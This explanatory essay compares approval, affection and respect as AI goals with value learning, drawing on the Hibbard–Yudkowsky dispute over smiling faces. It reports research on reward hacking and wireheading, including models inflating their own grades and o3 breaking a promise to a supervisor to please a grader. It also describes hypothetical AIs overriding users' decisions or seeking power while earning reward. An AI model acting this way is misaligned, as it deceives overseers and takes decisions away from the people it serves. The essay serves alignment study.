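# Approval, affection and respect as goals for AI, compared with learning human values

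## What it means to give an AI a motive

AI alignment is the field that tries to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue the ends people intend. Since about 2001, some researchers have proposed giving an AI one simple social motive, such as seeking people's approval, caring for them or respecting their choices. They expect good behaviour to follow from that motive. Others hold that no such motive captures what people care about. They propose value learning, in which an AI infers what people value from evidence, such as the choices people make, and stays uncertain about its conclusions.

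Approval, affection and respect are simple targets, meaning goals for an AI that can be stated in a word or two. An AI has a motive, as the term is used here, if its behaviour tends towards the same kind of outcome across many situations, including ones its makers never tried. This does not imply that the AI has feelings. A chess program, for example, has the motive of winning.

### Reward and the goal that training produces

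Engineers train modern AI systems, often by reinforcement learning, rather than writing motives into them line by line. The system tries actions, and a training process gives it a number, called the reward, for what it did. The process then adjusts the system to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely, and reward rises over time. The reward may come from a game's score, a program that checks answers, or people's ratings.

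A trained AI system can end up pursuing something other than what it was rewarded for, even when the reward was correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed this with a simple video game. The agent started at the left of each level and had to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. It received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned exactly the same reward in training, and the agent had learned the one that was apparently easier to learn.

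In another game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent that came to treat a means as an end. The agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where it made sense to pick up every key. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, though the extra keys gained it nothing. Langosco and colleagues compare this with human evolution, which selected for leaving descendants, yet people tend to care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have.

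An AI's goal can therefore differ from what its makers intended for two reasons. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls them goal misspecification, where the reward encourages the wrong thing, and goal misgeneralisation, where the system learns the wrong goal from limited training, which can happen even when the reward is right. Anyone who proposes affection as a goal for AI has to deal with both.

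More varied training helps. In the coin game, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a more systematic remedy, which is to concentrate training on the levels with the greatest regret, meaning the gap between the reward the agent earned and the most it could have earned. Standard training maximises average reward, which is barely affected by a rare level where two goals lead to different actions. In grid-world games, existing regret-based methods were better at preventing agents from learning the wrong goal, though they did not always find the policy that the theory prescribes. They also need training situations in which the right and wrong goals lead to different actions, which are easy to build for the coin game but much harder to build when the goals are affection and a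 good imitation of it.

The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that in most training, reward shapes an agent's motives rather than becoming what the agent wants. Rewarding an agent for picking up litter strengthens whatever inner routines led it to notice litter and pick it up. The result is an agent that seeks litter and has no particular interest in the reward itself.

A later experiment is hard to reconcile with a flat claim that trained systems ignore the source of their reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took snapshots of OpenAI's model o3 from a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each snapshot further on invented documents about the grader, the automated process that scores the model's output. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task,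 and the other's described a grader that rewards honesty. Both copies then faced a coding task in which they could either keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to get the work done. With a late snapshot, the copy with the task-rewarding grader broke the promise 87% of the time, and the copy with the honesty-rewarding grader 9% of the time. With an earlier snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. What the model had learned about its grader thus affected its behavior more later in training. The experiment does not settle whether satisfying the grader was the model's final goal or a means to something else, because the measure counts both.

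Good behaviour in training is weak evidence about an AI's motives. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* describes several motives that could produce the same highly rewarded behaviour. A system might seek reward, seek long-term power and earn reward to reach a position of influence, or follow a mix of habits that happened to score well, such as flattering users. The difference would show only after training, when the system had opportunities that training did not offer.

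### Proxies, Goodhart's law and wireheading

Most of what people want from an AI is hard to measure, so training usually relies on a proxy, something measurable that stands in for it. Schools similarly use exam marks as a proxy for learning. The marks are a fair guide to learning as long as nobody tries to raise them directly.

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is that a proxy optimized hard enough stops tracking the thing it stood for. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, recount a case from Hanoi in 1902. The French colonial government wanted fewer rats and paid for dead ones, and later, when the corpses became a nuisance, for tails alone. Residents handed in thousands of tails, but people began to notice live rats without tails, and some residents bred rats for the bounty. When the scheme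 ended, the breeders released their rats, and the city had more rats than before.

The Hanoi breeders knew what they were doing, but John and colleagues argue that any process that rewards or selects on an imperfect proxy creates pressure that pushes the proxy and the goal apart, whether or not anyone intends it. The divergence is often only partial, because something else in the system limits it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that, across a wide range of simulated environments, optimising the proxy tends to improve performance on the true goal at first, but makes it worse past a certain point. A developer who looks only at the early results would see the improvement and miss the later decline.

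Wireheading is getting reward by interfering with its source instead of doing the thing the reward stands for. The term goes back to experiments in 1954 in which rats with electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains stimulated themselves compulsively instead of going after food (described in Africa and Ting, 2025, *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*). *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compares wireheading to taking a drug that produces pleasure directly. Wireheading is a special case of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a reward. In ordinary reward hacking, the measuring instrument works as its designers planned but the plan was poor, whereas a wireheading agent interferes with the instrument itself.

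The incentive to tamper with the reward reading follows from a few assumptions. Suppose that the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, that honest work earns at most *r* on average, with *r* below 1, and that the agent can always take an action that sets the reading to 1. An agent that tampers at every step receives the maximum reward forever. An agent that works honestly for one step and then tampers forever loses at least 1 − *r* on average in that first step, which it can never recover. Tampering from the start therefore earns more reward, however much or little the agent discounts the future.

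Africa and Ting tested the prediction on two small language models by having each model grade its own answers. When the grade served as the reward, Llama-3.1-8B soon received close to the full reward on a summarising task, while its accuracy was about 0.05. With an outside grader, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Some of the inflation was overconfidence, because models overrated their summaries by about 0.55 even when the grade did not affect the reward. When the grade was the reward, the gap grew to about 0.92.

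### Why a goal can fail as a system grows stronger

Suppose a tutoring program has the goal of raising its pupils' exam marks. If it can only explain algebra, it will do that as well as it can, and the pupils will learn. A more capable version predicts the exam questions and drills the pupils on the answers. A version with access to the school's computers can change the marks. All three have the same goal, which looked harmless in the first only because that program had no better way to raise marks than teaching. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) cites experiments by Pan and colleagues that fit this pattern. More capable agents exploited faulty rewards more, sometimes with a sudden increase. Tests on a weak system can therefore make a goal seem safe when it would be unsafe in a more capable system.

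Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, imagine an extreme case, a "Golem Genie" that has unlimited power and follows its instructions to the letter. If told to satisfy human desires as fully as possible, it could build a world that caters to billions of conflicting wishes, or it could rewire everyone's brain so that people want only to lie quietly on the ground. The rewiring scores higher on the measure the genie was given.

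The genie's literal-mindedness now looks dated, since language models cope well with loosely worded requests. But a model can understand a request without having it as a goal. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues chose as an illustration, a user asked o3 for an odd number, but a block of data in the prompt showed that a grader rewarded even ones. The model satisfied the grader instead of the user, and nothing suggests that it had misread the request.

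Weak systems fail in their own ways, even when the reward is modest. Metoyer trained agents to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, and added a second reward for relieving built-in "needs", which could total at most 0.75 per attempt. Pressing a button reset the needs at once. With the button available, agents learned the task in 2 of 80 runs, against 71 of 80 without it. Yet they would have earned more by finishing the task, since on each of 200 sampled layouts some route to the goal earned at least 1.46 in total. An ideal agent would have pressed the button once or twice and then gone through the door, but these agents rarely got that far. In one version of the set-up, a penalty of 0.1 per press was enough for agents to learn the task in every run.

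### The appeal of a simple motive, and the alternative

A simple social motive is appealing partly because anyone can state and understand it. People already have such motives, and a person who is fond of someone will often treat them well in situations that no rule covers. Rules have a poor record by comparison. The best-known, Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, require a robot to avoid harming people, obey them and preserve itself, in that order of priority. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of safety proposals, find these laws too ambiguous to implement and, once defined exactly, contradictory in many situations. Muehlhauser and Helm add that a powerful system would try to get around a rule that was not among its goals, while making a rule such as "do not harm humans" one of its goals would require a definition of harm that nobody has.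 The computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who proposed in 2001 that machines should love people, also objected that rules leave loopholes, which an AI that cares about people would have no reason to look for.

Designers who use value learning suspect that any short formula, even "love people", leaves out too much, so they specify how the AI should find out what people value rather than specifying the values themselves. In one version that Sotala and Yampolskiy describe, the AI begins with many candidate accounts of what people want, gives each a probability, and looks for those that best match human preferences. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent tries to maximise reward. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, instead treat reward as evidence about what is valuable, and restrict the agent's actions so that it has no incentive to falsify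 that evidence. However, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they merely believe will help them get it.

### A business plan

For example, a user might show an AI assistant a plan for a new business that they love and ask what it thinks. The assistant has good reason to expect the business to fail, but it can't be certain. Praise would please the user today, but the failure would hurt later. The money and the decision both belong to the user. The assistant also doesn't know what the user most hopes to get out of the business, which might be an income, independence, or the satisfaction of having tried.

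An assistant might be motivated by approval, affection or respect, or it might still be trying to learn what this user values. Its first reply only partly shows what difference the motive makes, because a tactful warning could come from any of these motives, or from a habit that earned good ratings in training. It also matters what the assistant would do if the user took the warning badly, and what it would do if it could act as well as talk. It might, for example, rewrite the user's plan, write to the bank, or spend the next few months gently changing the user's mind.

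## What approval, affection and respect could mean as goals

Approval, affection and respect can each mean several goals that would lead an AI to act differently, so narrower definitions help. An approval target is the goal that people judge the AI favorably. A care target is the goal that people fare well, whatever they think of the AI. A respect target is the goal that people keep making their own choices.

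### Being liked and liking

An AI with affection as its goal might want people's affection, or it might have affection for them. In the first case, the assistant reviewing the business plan wants the user to be fond of it, and praise is an easy way to achieve that. In the second, it wants the user to do well, and would give a warning even if that made the user like it less. The two motives often produce the same behaviour, because people tend to like those who look after them, but the behaviour differs when helping someone means annoying them.

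Affection as a goal could mean wanting people's affection or having affection for them. The first is a way of seeking approval, and only the second is a way of caring about people. "Respect" is ambiguous in the same way, since an AI might want people's esteem or might show them consideration.

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, the eighteenth-century philosopher Adam Smith described another goal, which is easy to confuse with wanting to be liked. He wrote that people want "not only to be loved, but to be lovely", meaning that they want to deserve love, and to deserve praise even if nobody gives it. *Love Redirected* describes Smith's ideal wise man as caring little for actual praise and blame and taking the viewpoint of an imagined "impartial spectator". An AI with this goal would have no reason to flatter, because praise won by flattery is undeserved. Its designers would still have to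 work out what an impartial spectator approves of, which is most of the original problem.

Psychology has no ready definition either. In *Defining Social Reward*, Stijovic, Siegel and colleagues reviewed 384 experimental studies that used the term "social reward" and noted that the field has no agreed account of what makes a reward social. Experiments on people have used smiles, attractive faces, signs of approval and the chance to share something, while those on rodents have used play, grooming and huddling. Even a smile is ambiguous, since it may express approval of the AI or happiness about something else. An early dispute about AI concerned the use of smiles as a measure of happiness.

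### What it would be to care about someone

Affection for people can also mean more than one thing. Shpall's *A Tripartite Theory of Love* (2018) defines love as devotion that makes the lover vulnerable and expresses liking, where liking means finding pleasure or satisfaction in engaging with someone. Devotion is the part that a goal of caring for people needs, because an AI that merely liked its user would have a reason to keep the conversation going but no particular reason to make sure the business survived.

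The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt describes love in a way that comes close to a goal one could give a machine. *What Can We Learn About Romantic Love from Harry Frankfurt's Account* (McKeever, 2019) sets out four features that Frankfurt attributes to love of any kind. Love consists mainly in a disinterested concern for the loved person's wellbeing. It is for that particular individual, so even an exact duplicate could not replace them. The lover takes the loved one's interests as their own, and cannot start or stop loving at will.

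Love's concern for wellbeing is nearly the definition of a care target, but its attachment to one individual is a poor fit for an assistant with millions of users. In McKeever's example, a person gives money to a homeless woman and then forgets about her. The donor's concern is disinterested, but it isn't love, because any other homeless person could have taken her place. A care target that covered everybody would resemble this donor's benevolence more than love. That may be an advantage, since people often favour those they love over strangers, but it leaves open which beings the AI should care about.

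David Velleman, another American philosopher, denies that love has an aim. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Love* (2005) explains his view, love is a response to a person's worth that lowers our emotional defences, and the wish to help is only its usual effect. Someone can love a troublesome relative without wanting to be near them or help them. The encyclopedia answers that the wish to help may be present in such cases but outweighed by a stronger wish to keep away. Even if Velleman is right, a machine that reliably wants people to fare well has the motive the designer was after, though having that motive doesn't amount to loving them.

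The philosopher Kyla Ebels-Duggan raises a more practical objection to Frankfurt's account. If love is concern for someone's wellbeing, the lover finds out what would be good for the beloved and brings it about, if necessary by thwarting the beloved's own efforts. An assistant with this motive might write to the bank to stop the user's loan. Defenders can reply that running one's own life is normally part of wellbeing, so real concern would protect it. They may also accept that overriding a loved one is sometimes justified.

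"Care" therefore has at least two readings. Wellbeing could be whatever the AI calculates to be good for the person, or it could include having decided for oneself. Under the second reading, the AI would usually leave the bank alone. But it would still weigh the user's independence against other goods, and a large enough loss could outweigh that independence.

In *Machine Love*, Lehman (2023) proposes a care target of the second sort, which is to give people unconditional support in pursuing their own growth. The machine need not feel anything or pretend to. Lehman borrows from the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm, who thought of love as a skill that requires care for the other person, responsiveness, respect for their autonomy and a deepening knowledge of them.

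### Two kinds of respect

In 1977 the philosopher Stephen Darwall asked how everyone can have a claim to respect if some people deserve it and others don't. He answered that the word refers to two attitudes. Appraisal respect is thinking highly of a person, mainly for their character, and it comes in degrees. Recognition respect is a disposition to give some fact its proper weight when deciding what to do, and to limit one's conduct accordingly. As Lingle illustrates in *Rethinking Respect*, a person can respect a decision they think poorly of, normally just by not interfering, but can't respect someone's character without thinking highly of it.

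Appraisal respect, which depends on thinking well of a person's character or conduct, would make a bad goal for an AI. If an assistant's respect for users depended on the quality of their plans, the people who planned worst would have the least protection from being overruled. Appraisal respect might also make the AI want approval. Lingle argues that people who respect someone's character want that person's good opinion. He imagines a man called Stony who admires the virtues of a woman called Saint but feels no pride or shame at her judgements of him, treating them like corrections from a maths tutor. Lingle doubts that this is respect. If Lingle is right, an AI that looked up to its users would tend to care what they thought of it.

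A respect target should therefore be a form of recognition respect, in which the AI recognises that the decision belongs to the user. This need not involve a feeling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003) points out that respect can consist of behaviour alone, as when drivers respect a speed limit.

Philosophers disagree about how demanding recognition respect is. Some treat it as a constraint against humiliating people, violating their rights or interfering with their attempts to govern their own lives. Others add positive duties, such as helping people pursue their ends or protecting them from decisions that would harm them. An AI that accepted this last duty could write to the bank out of respect. The respect target, as defined here, is narrower. It requires the AI to leave the decision with the person and forbids it to lie to them or secretly influence what they want,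 because a decision produced that way is no longer fully theirs.

### Whose approval, of what, and when

An AI could seek the approval a person gives now, the approval they will give later, or the approval they would give if they knew the relevant facts and had thought them through. Praising a flawed business plan, for example, wins approval now but probably loses it later. The person may never give the third kind of approval, so the AI has to estimate it from what it knows about them, which is already something close to value learning.

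An AI could also tamper with later approval, because it has time to change the person before they give it. If the AI goes by the person's judgement before it acts, the action cannot make that judgement more favourable. This is one reason some researchers have designed agents around present approval. Over a long series of actions, though, each action can affect the judgement that guides the next.

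People can approve of an act or of its result. Suppose an AI assistant forges a reference to get a user a loan. The user, unaware of the forgery, is delighted with the loan but would be appalled by how the assistant got it. Judging acts avoids this problem, but only if people can see and understand what the AI is doing. Judging results is easier, but it rewards luck and concealment as well as good work.

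It also matters whose approval counts. The user may love the plan while their spouse, whose savings would pay for it, does not. The company that runs the assistant might also have a view.

### Four hard cases

Frankfurt's example of a person divided against himself is an addict who wants a drug and also wants not to want it. Pomona College lecture notes quote Frankfurt's description of the craving as "a force other than his own". Suppose that this man asks an AI to order the drug. An AI that seeks his present approval orders it, which is clearly wrong. If the AI seeks his later approval, the answer depends on how much later, because he may be grateful that evening and sorry a year afterwards. An AI that seeks his informed approval rightly refuses, since on reflection he sides against the craving. An AI that aims to care for him also refuses, but it might go on to lock him in if it didn't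 count his independence as part of his wellbeing. An AI that aims to respect him must not hide drugs he already has, though it doesn't have to order more.

Not every addict is divided in this way. Frankfurt contrasts the unwilling addict with a "wanton", who has no preference about which of his desires he acts on. When a wanton reflects, he may find no wish that opposes his craving, and then there is no clear answer about what he would approve of if informed. A system that infers what people want from what they choose does even worse. Lehman notes that if choices always reveal what a person truly wants, addiction is impossible by definition.

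Suppose a three-year-old refuses a medicine she needs because it tastes bad. Her parents' approval would lead an AI to the right decision, and so, most likely, would her own approval twenty years later, but her present approval would not. Informed approval is harder to apply here than it seems, because she may not lack information. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) cites an experiment in which children could point to a tray with five treats or a tray with two, knowing that they would get the treats from the other tray. Three-year-olds often pointed to the five anyway. The AI also can't appeal to a child's deeper wish, as it could with the addict, if Frankfurt is right that children have no wishes about their own wishes, a view that MIT OpenCourseWare's *Frankfurt II* attributes to him.

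An AI whose goal is care would give a sick child her medicine even if she refused it. An AI whose goal is respect would go wrong if it treated her refusal as final, so its designers would have to limit that goal to people who are able to decide for themselves. Some philosophical accounts of who is owed respect would exclude very young children for a similar reason. But any such limit gives power to whoever applies it, and an AI that could declare people incompetent might do so to many adults.

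Suppose a fraudster has persuaded someone to move their savings into a fund that doesn't exist, and the person asks the AI to make the transfer. Present approval counts in favour of the transfer. Later approval counts against it if the fraud comes to light, but a victim who never finds out, or dies first, may approve to the end. Informed approval counts against it either way. An AI whose respect target covered only the request would send the money, while one with the fuller target would tell the person what it knows and leave the decision to them. Some victims will not believe the warning, and the AI would then have to let them go ahead or at most decline to help. An AI with a care target would block the payment. But if that target equated faring well with feeling happy, the AI would have no objection to a pleasant deception that lasted, including one of its own.

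The hardest of the four cases is the person whose tastes the AI has changed. Suppose a user liked long novels, but over two years a recommendation system gradually led them to prefer short clips, which it can supply endlessly. The user approved of each recommendation at the time and now approves of the overall result, so the system meets the standards of both present and later approval. Whether it meets the standard of informed approval depends on whose reflection counts, because the user with the old tastes and the user with the new ones may disagree even when both know all the facts.

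Different targets for care also lead to different judgments here. If faring well means getting what one wants, the user is faring very well. Lehman rejects that definition and built a small simulation to show why. An agent moves around a grid to satisfy five needs, ranging from shelter to self-realisation, and returns to the most attractive source of each that it remembers. In one version of the grid, more attractive sources meet needs better. In another, Lehman adds sources of belonging that attract the agent more but satisfy it less, to represent products engineered to hold attention. Lehman hypothesises that the agent engages more with its surroundings in the second grid but flourishes less. An AI would then prefer the second grid if it measured engagement, but the first if it measured met needs.

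A respect target seems to give the right verdict, since the system influenced the user's wishes without telling them. But it can't condemn every change of taste. A good music teacher also leaves pupils wanting new things, and people revise their values for good reasons when circumstances change. Sotala's example is American property law, which traditionally gave landowners control of all the air above their land. After the aeroplane was invented, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld the change in 1946. An AI that held people to their earlier values would have stopped planes from flying over private land. The teacher and the recommendation system probably differ in whether the person could see what was happening and would have agreed to it. That test is plausible, but it relies on informed approval again, this time of the influence itself.

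### When people disagree

The cases so far involve one person to please, look after or leave alone. A group of people may have no option that it approves of most, even if each member has a clear and stable view. Suppose three users share an assistant that can do A, B or C.

| User | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

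Users 1 and 3 prefer A to B, users 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and users 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each preference has a two-to-one majority, but together they form a cycle, a pattern known as Condorcet's paradox. Whichever option the assistant chooses, two of the three users would have preferred the same other option.

Holding the votes one after another produces a winner, but the winner depends on the order. If the assistant asks the users to choose between A and B and then puts the winner against C, A wins the first vote and C wins the second. If it starts with B and C, the final winner is A, and if it starts with C and A, the final winner is B. An AI that preferred one option could make it win by choosing the order of the votes, and a majority would still approve each step.

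Ratings show how strongly users feel, which rankings leave out. If every user gives 10 points to their first choice, 5 to their second and none to their third, each option gets 15 points. If user 1 likes B almost as much as A and gives it 9, B wins with 19. But the total makes sense only if one user's 9 means the same as another's, and users can gain by exaggerating. User 3, who likes B least, can give A 10 points instead of 5, and A then wins with 20.

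One reply is to restrict the target to a single person, such as the user. This removes the circularity and suits decisions that are the user's own. But it does not protect the spouse whose savings are at stake, or anyone else the user's instructions might harm.

Another reply is to restrict the target to matters on which people agree. Hardly anyone approves of an assistant that poisons or robs them, and no circle can arise when everyone ranks the options the same way. Partial agreement is often enough to prevent one. If three people want the heating at 18, 20 and 22 degrees, and each prefers settings closer to their own, then 20 beats each of the others by two votes to one. The circle among A, B and C depends on each option being somebody's last choice, and nobody here puts 20 degrees last.

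Having more than one user also creates a problem for care and respect targets, though in a different form. An AI that cares about all three users has to weigh a gain to one against a loss to another, and Frankfurt's account of love for a particular individual provides no way to do this. An AI that aims at respect can leave each user's private affairs to that user, but when three people share one thermostat, it cannot leave the setting entirely to each of them.

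## Machines trained to love humans, and the dispute over smiling faces

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) proposed that the basic emotion of intelligent machines should be unconditional love for all humans, by which he meant wanting people to be happy and to prosper. The machines would learn to tell how people were faring from their faces, voices and bodies. He expected people to build intelligent machines within about a hundred years, and machines far more intelligent than humans soon afterwards.

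### Hibbard's proposal

Under the plan, engineers first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in facial expressions, voices and body language. They then build this learned recognition into more complex machines as a fixed reward, which is positive when people are happy and negative when they are unhappy. The complex machines also learn to predict people's future happiness, much as trading programs predict share prices, and these predictions count towards the reward. Hibbard suggested adding predictions of health, wealth and other measures of quality of life. If its predictions were good, such a machine would have a reason to refuse someone a pleasure that leads to misery.

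Hibbard wanted machines to care about people, but much of the reward was a proxy, the visible and audible signs of happiness. He foresaw some of the ways it could go wrong, including reducing everything to a single number, such as average happiness. Suppose that nine people have a happiness of 8 out of 10 and a tenth has 2. The average is 7.4, and it rises to 8 if the tenth person dies.

Hibbard modeled the machine's love for people on a mother's love for her children, a comparison the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton also used much later. A mother values each child and puts her effort where it is needed. Love usually includes wanting to be with the loved one, which could be oppressive in a machine, so Hibbard suggested rewarding the machine when people want to be with it. It would then try to attract their company without forcing itself on them. But this reward also gives the machine a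 motive to be liked, and therefore to charm people. Hibbard ruled out giving the machine any values that served its own interests, because people would not understand its thinking well enough to resolve conflicts between its interests and theirs.

Three years later, Hibbard revised his plan so that the recognition of happiness was no longer fixed. He thought machine intelligence would change the world and that a fixed recogniser might not keep up. *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004) therefore described two sets of learning processes that run side by side. One learns to recognise humans and their happiness, and earns reward when the humans it currently recognises agree with it. The other learns how to act, and earns reward when people are happy by the first set's current definition.

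The 2004 version also weights long-term happiness heavily, and unhappiness more than happiness. It may keep counting people after their deaths, at the lowest possible value. If that value is 0, the tenth person's death in the example of the ten people would lower the average from 7.4 to 7.2 instead of raising it. Hibbard regarded such details as political questions for an informed public to settle.

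### The objection from smiling faces

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, had been arguing with Hibbard on mailing lists since 2002. In an email that year, Yudkowsky asked what would happen if happiness turned out not to be what people really wanted, and how the design would recover from its programmers' philosophical mistakes. In 2003 he objected that either a drug or vast numbers of microscopic mannequins with happy expressions could satisfy Hibbard's reward. In a book chapter he circulated in draft in 2006, he replaced the mannequins with smiley faces and asked whether an AI with Hibbard's reward would end up covering the galaxy with molecule-sized pictures of them.

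Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008) gives the fullest version of the argument, starting from the premise that a finite set of labelled examples fits many different concepts. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a story about the US Army that he had never managed to trace to a source and that may be untrue. In the story, researchers trained a neural network to tell photographs of camouflaged tanks from photographs of empty forest. It classified all their photographs correctly, including those held back from training, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, because the researchers' tank pictures were all taken on cloudy days and their forest pictures on sunny days.

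Many concepts can fit the same labels. For example, a two-by-two grid of squares, each black or white, can form 2⁴ = 16 pictures. If a concept is any way of sorting all 16 into "yes" and "no", there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 concepts. After a teacher labels 10 of the pictures, each of the other 6 could still be "yes" or "no", so 2⁶ = 64 concepts fit every label. For any unlabelled picture, 32 of those concepts put it in "yes" and 32 put it in "no", so the labels alone give no guidance on how to classify it.

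Learners overcome this by favouring some concepts from the start, which is called inductive bias. Suppose a learner considers only rules of the form "yes if at least *k* squares are black". There are six such rules, with *k* from 0 to 5, and two labels can be enough to choose between them. If a picture with only its top two squares black is a "yes" and a picture with one black square is a "no", then *k* must be 2. But the teacher may have meant "yes if the top row is black", which also fits both labels. If so, the learner will get some pictures wrong however many labels it receives, because it cannot represent that rule.

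The number of possible concepts grows very quickly. Yudkowsky's *Superexponential Conceptspace, and Simple Words* (2008) gives the example of learning which days are good for tennis from the sky, temperature, humidity and wind. There are only 24 kinds of day but 16,777,216 possible concepts, of which a standard simple learner considers 109. Yudkowsky concludes that learning is nearly all inductive bias, because bias rules out far more concepts than evidence does.

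The counting is correct, but it applies to every concept, including "cat" and "the digit 7", which machines learn well. It shows that success depends on the learner's bias, but not whether that bias suits the concept "happy". The argument therefore also needs the premise that the intended boundary of such a concept depends on people's other values. Yudkowsky argues that someone who rejects a molecular smiley as a smile does so because they do not want the AI to make molecular smileys. If the same person were sorting works of art, they might readily say that the *Mona Lisa* is smiling, even though the face is only paint.

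New technology also raises new moral questions. Yudkowsky's example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support became the subject of a public dispute. An AI could not learn from pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece whether switching off her life support would be murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so the considerations that matter in her case would not affect how anyone labeled those pictures.

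The remaining premise is that a strong optimiser will reach cases that nobody labelled. The table shows two concepts that agree on every case in a small training set.

| Item | Label in training | "A person smiling" | "Anything shaped like a smile" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling person | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Frowning person | No | No | No |
| Cat | No | No | No |
| Boat | No | No | No |
| Molecular smiley | Never shown | No | Yes |

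A weak AI with the second concept can produce smiles only by pleasing the people around it, so it passes every test. If it later gains the ability to build things out of molecules, making smileys will be by far the easiest way to produce what it counts as smiles. By then it may be too late to add the missing label. Yudkowsky wrote in a 2006 email to Hibbard that a vast number of smileys would outweigh people's frantic frowns.

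*Magical Categories* adds that the plan would fail even if the AI had a perfect concept of a smile, because the AI could wire human faces into permanent smiles. This differs from the first failure, in which the AI learns the wrong concept, because the problem here is that smiles are only a proxy for what the designers wanted.

The 2004 revision has the same problem, in Yudkowsky's view, because "agreement" is also a learned concept. In another email from 2006, he imagined an AI that counts molecular loudspeakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" as people agreeing with it. Hibbard's design is vulnerable to this because the recogniser is trained on the agreement of those it already recognises as human. If it ever classified loudspeakers as human, their agreement would confirm the mistake.

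### Telling a smiley from a face

Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself. He argued that Yudkowsky's story requires an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley from a human face, which even simple neural networks could be trained to do. In an email the same year, Hibbard wrote that any superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than we do and would "certainly not be fooled". He also asked to be judged on his 2004 design, because he had given up the fixed recogniser.

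Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could tell a picture of a smiley from a photograph of a human face. A trivial program could too, since the pixels differ. But two photographs of the same smiling woman from slightly different angles also differ, and Hibbard wanted both to count as smiles. The pictures alone don't determine which differences affect the AI's score. In the tank story, a far larger network trained on the same photographs could also have learned to detect the weather instead of tanks. This wouldn't mean the network lacked intelligence, because the same result would have been correct if the army had wanted a weather detector.

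An AI is its code. Yudkowsky thought Hibbard was instead imagining an AI that reads its code as a set of instructions and rejects them if they seem foolish. An AI may understand exactly what its designers meant by "happy", but it will act on that understanding only if its design or training makes it do so.

Hibbard gave a better answer in a 2003 email, when the objection was still about mannequins. He wrote that babies love their mothers because of simple rewards such as warmth, milk, touch and smiles, and that as a baby learns about the world, those rewards become connected to a rich set of values about the mother herself. Hibbard said that he loved to hear happiness in his wife's voice, but that his model of the world never led him to consider drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. He expected any truly intelligent machine to develop richer values from its simple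 rewards in the same way.

Childhood shows that crude rewards can grow into real concern for a person in at least one kind of learner. But a baby's brain evolved over a long history of life in social groups. Yudkowsky had argued in 2002 that human altruism depends on specific selection pressures, and that an AI would not acquire the complexity of that altruism from reinforcement alone. Neither he nor Hibbard had evidence about how a capable machine would generalise. Yudkowsky's argument about smiley faces refutes Hibbard's charge of contradiction, but it establishes only that an AI could learn the smiley concept. How likely that is depends on the learner's inductive bias, which nobody in 2006 could examine in a system of the relevant kind.

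### The complexity of value

A more general claim, the complexity-of-value thesis, underlies the dispute over smiles. *Complexity of value*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, defines it as the claim that an AI would need a large amount of information about what is valuable if it had to do the right thing without looking any further at humans. Under this thesis, any goal short enough to write in a few lines would lead to unacceptable outcomes. The article cites the American philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people seem to value for their own sake, which includes life, health, happiness, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, achievement, adventure and the good opinion of others.

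One could object that most of these matter only because they make people happy. Arbital responds by considering other ways to produce the happiness. An AI that can change the world only slightly might well give people more freedom, because freedom makes them a little happier. A much more powerful AI could produce far more happiness with a large number of brains set to maximum pleasure, and would no longer need freedom to do so. If that outcome seems terrible, then freedom is not valuable merely as a means to happiness.

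The thesis has three parts, and they are not equally secure:

- Value is intrinsically complex, in that it consists of many independent facts that no simple rule generates. An AI asked to create "worthwhile happiness" might propose a brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, then a person in a perfect simulation, and each correction would bring in something that the earlier ones did not imply. Frankena's list makes this part plausible.
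- Value is incompressible, so no clever formula will sum it up. Arbital points out that hardly any strings of 1,000 bytes can be shortened even to 990. That is true of strings chosen at random, but human values came from evolution and culture and may contain more pattern than a random string. The long record of failed attempts to reduce all value to one principle is better evidence.
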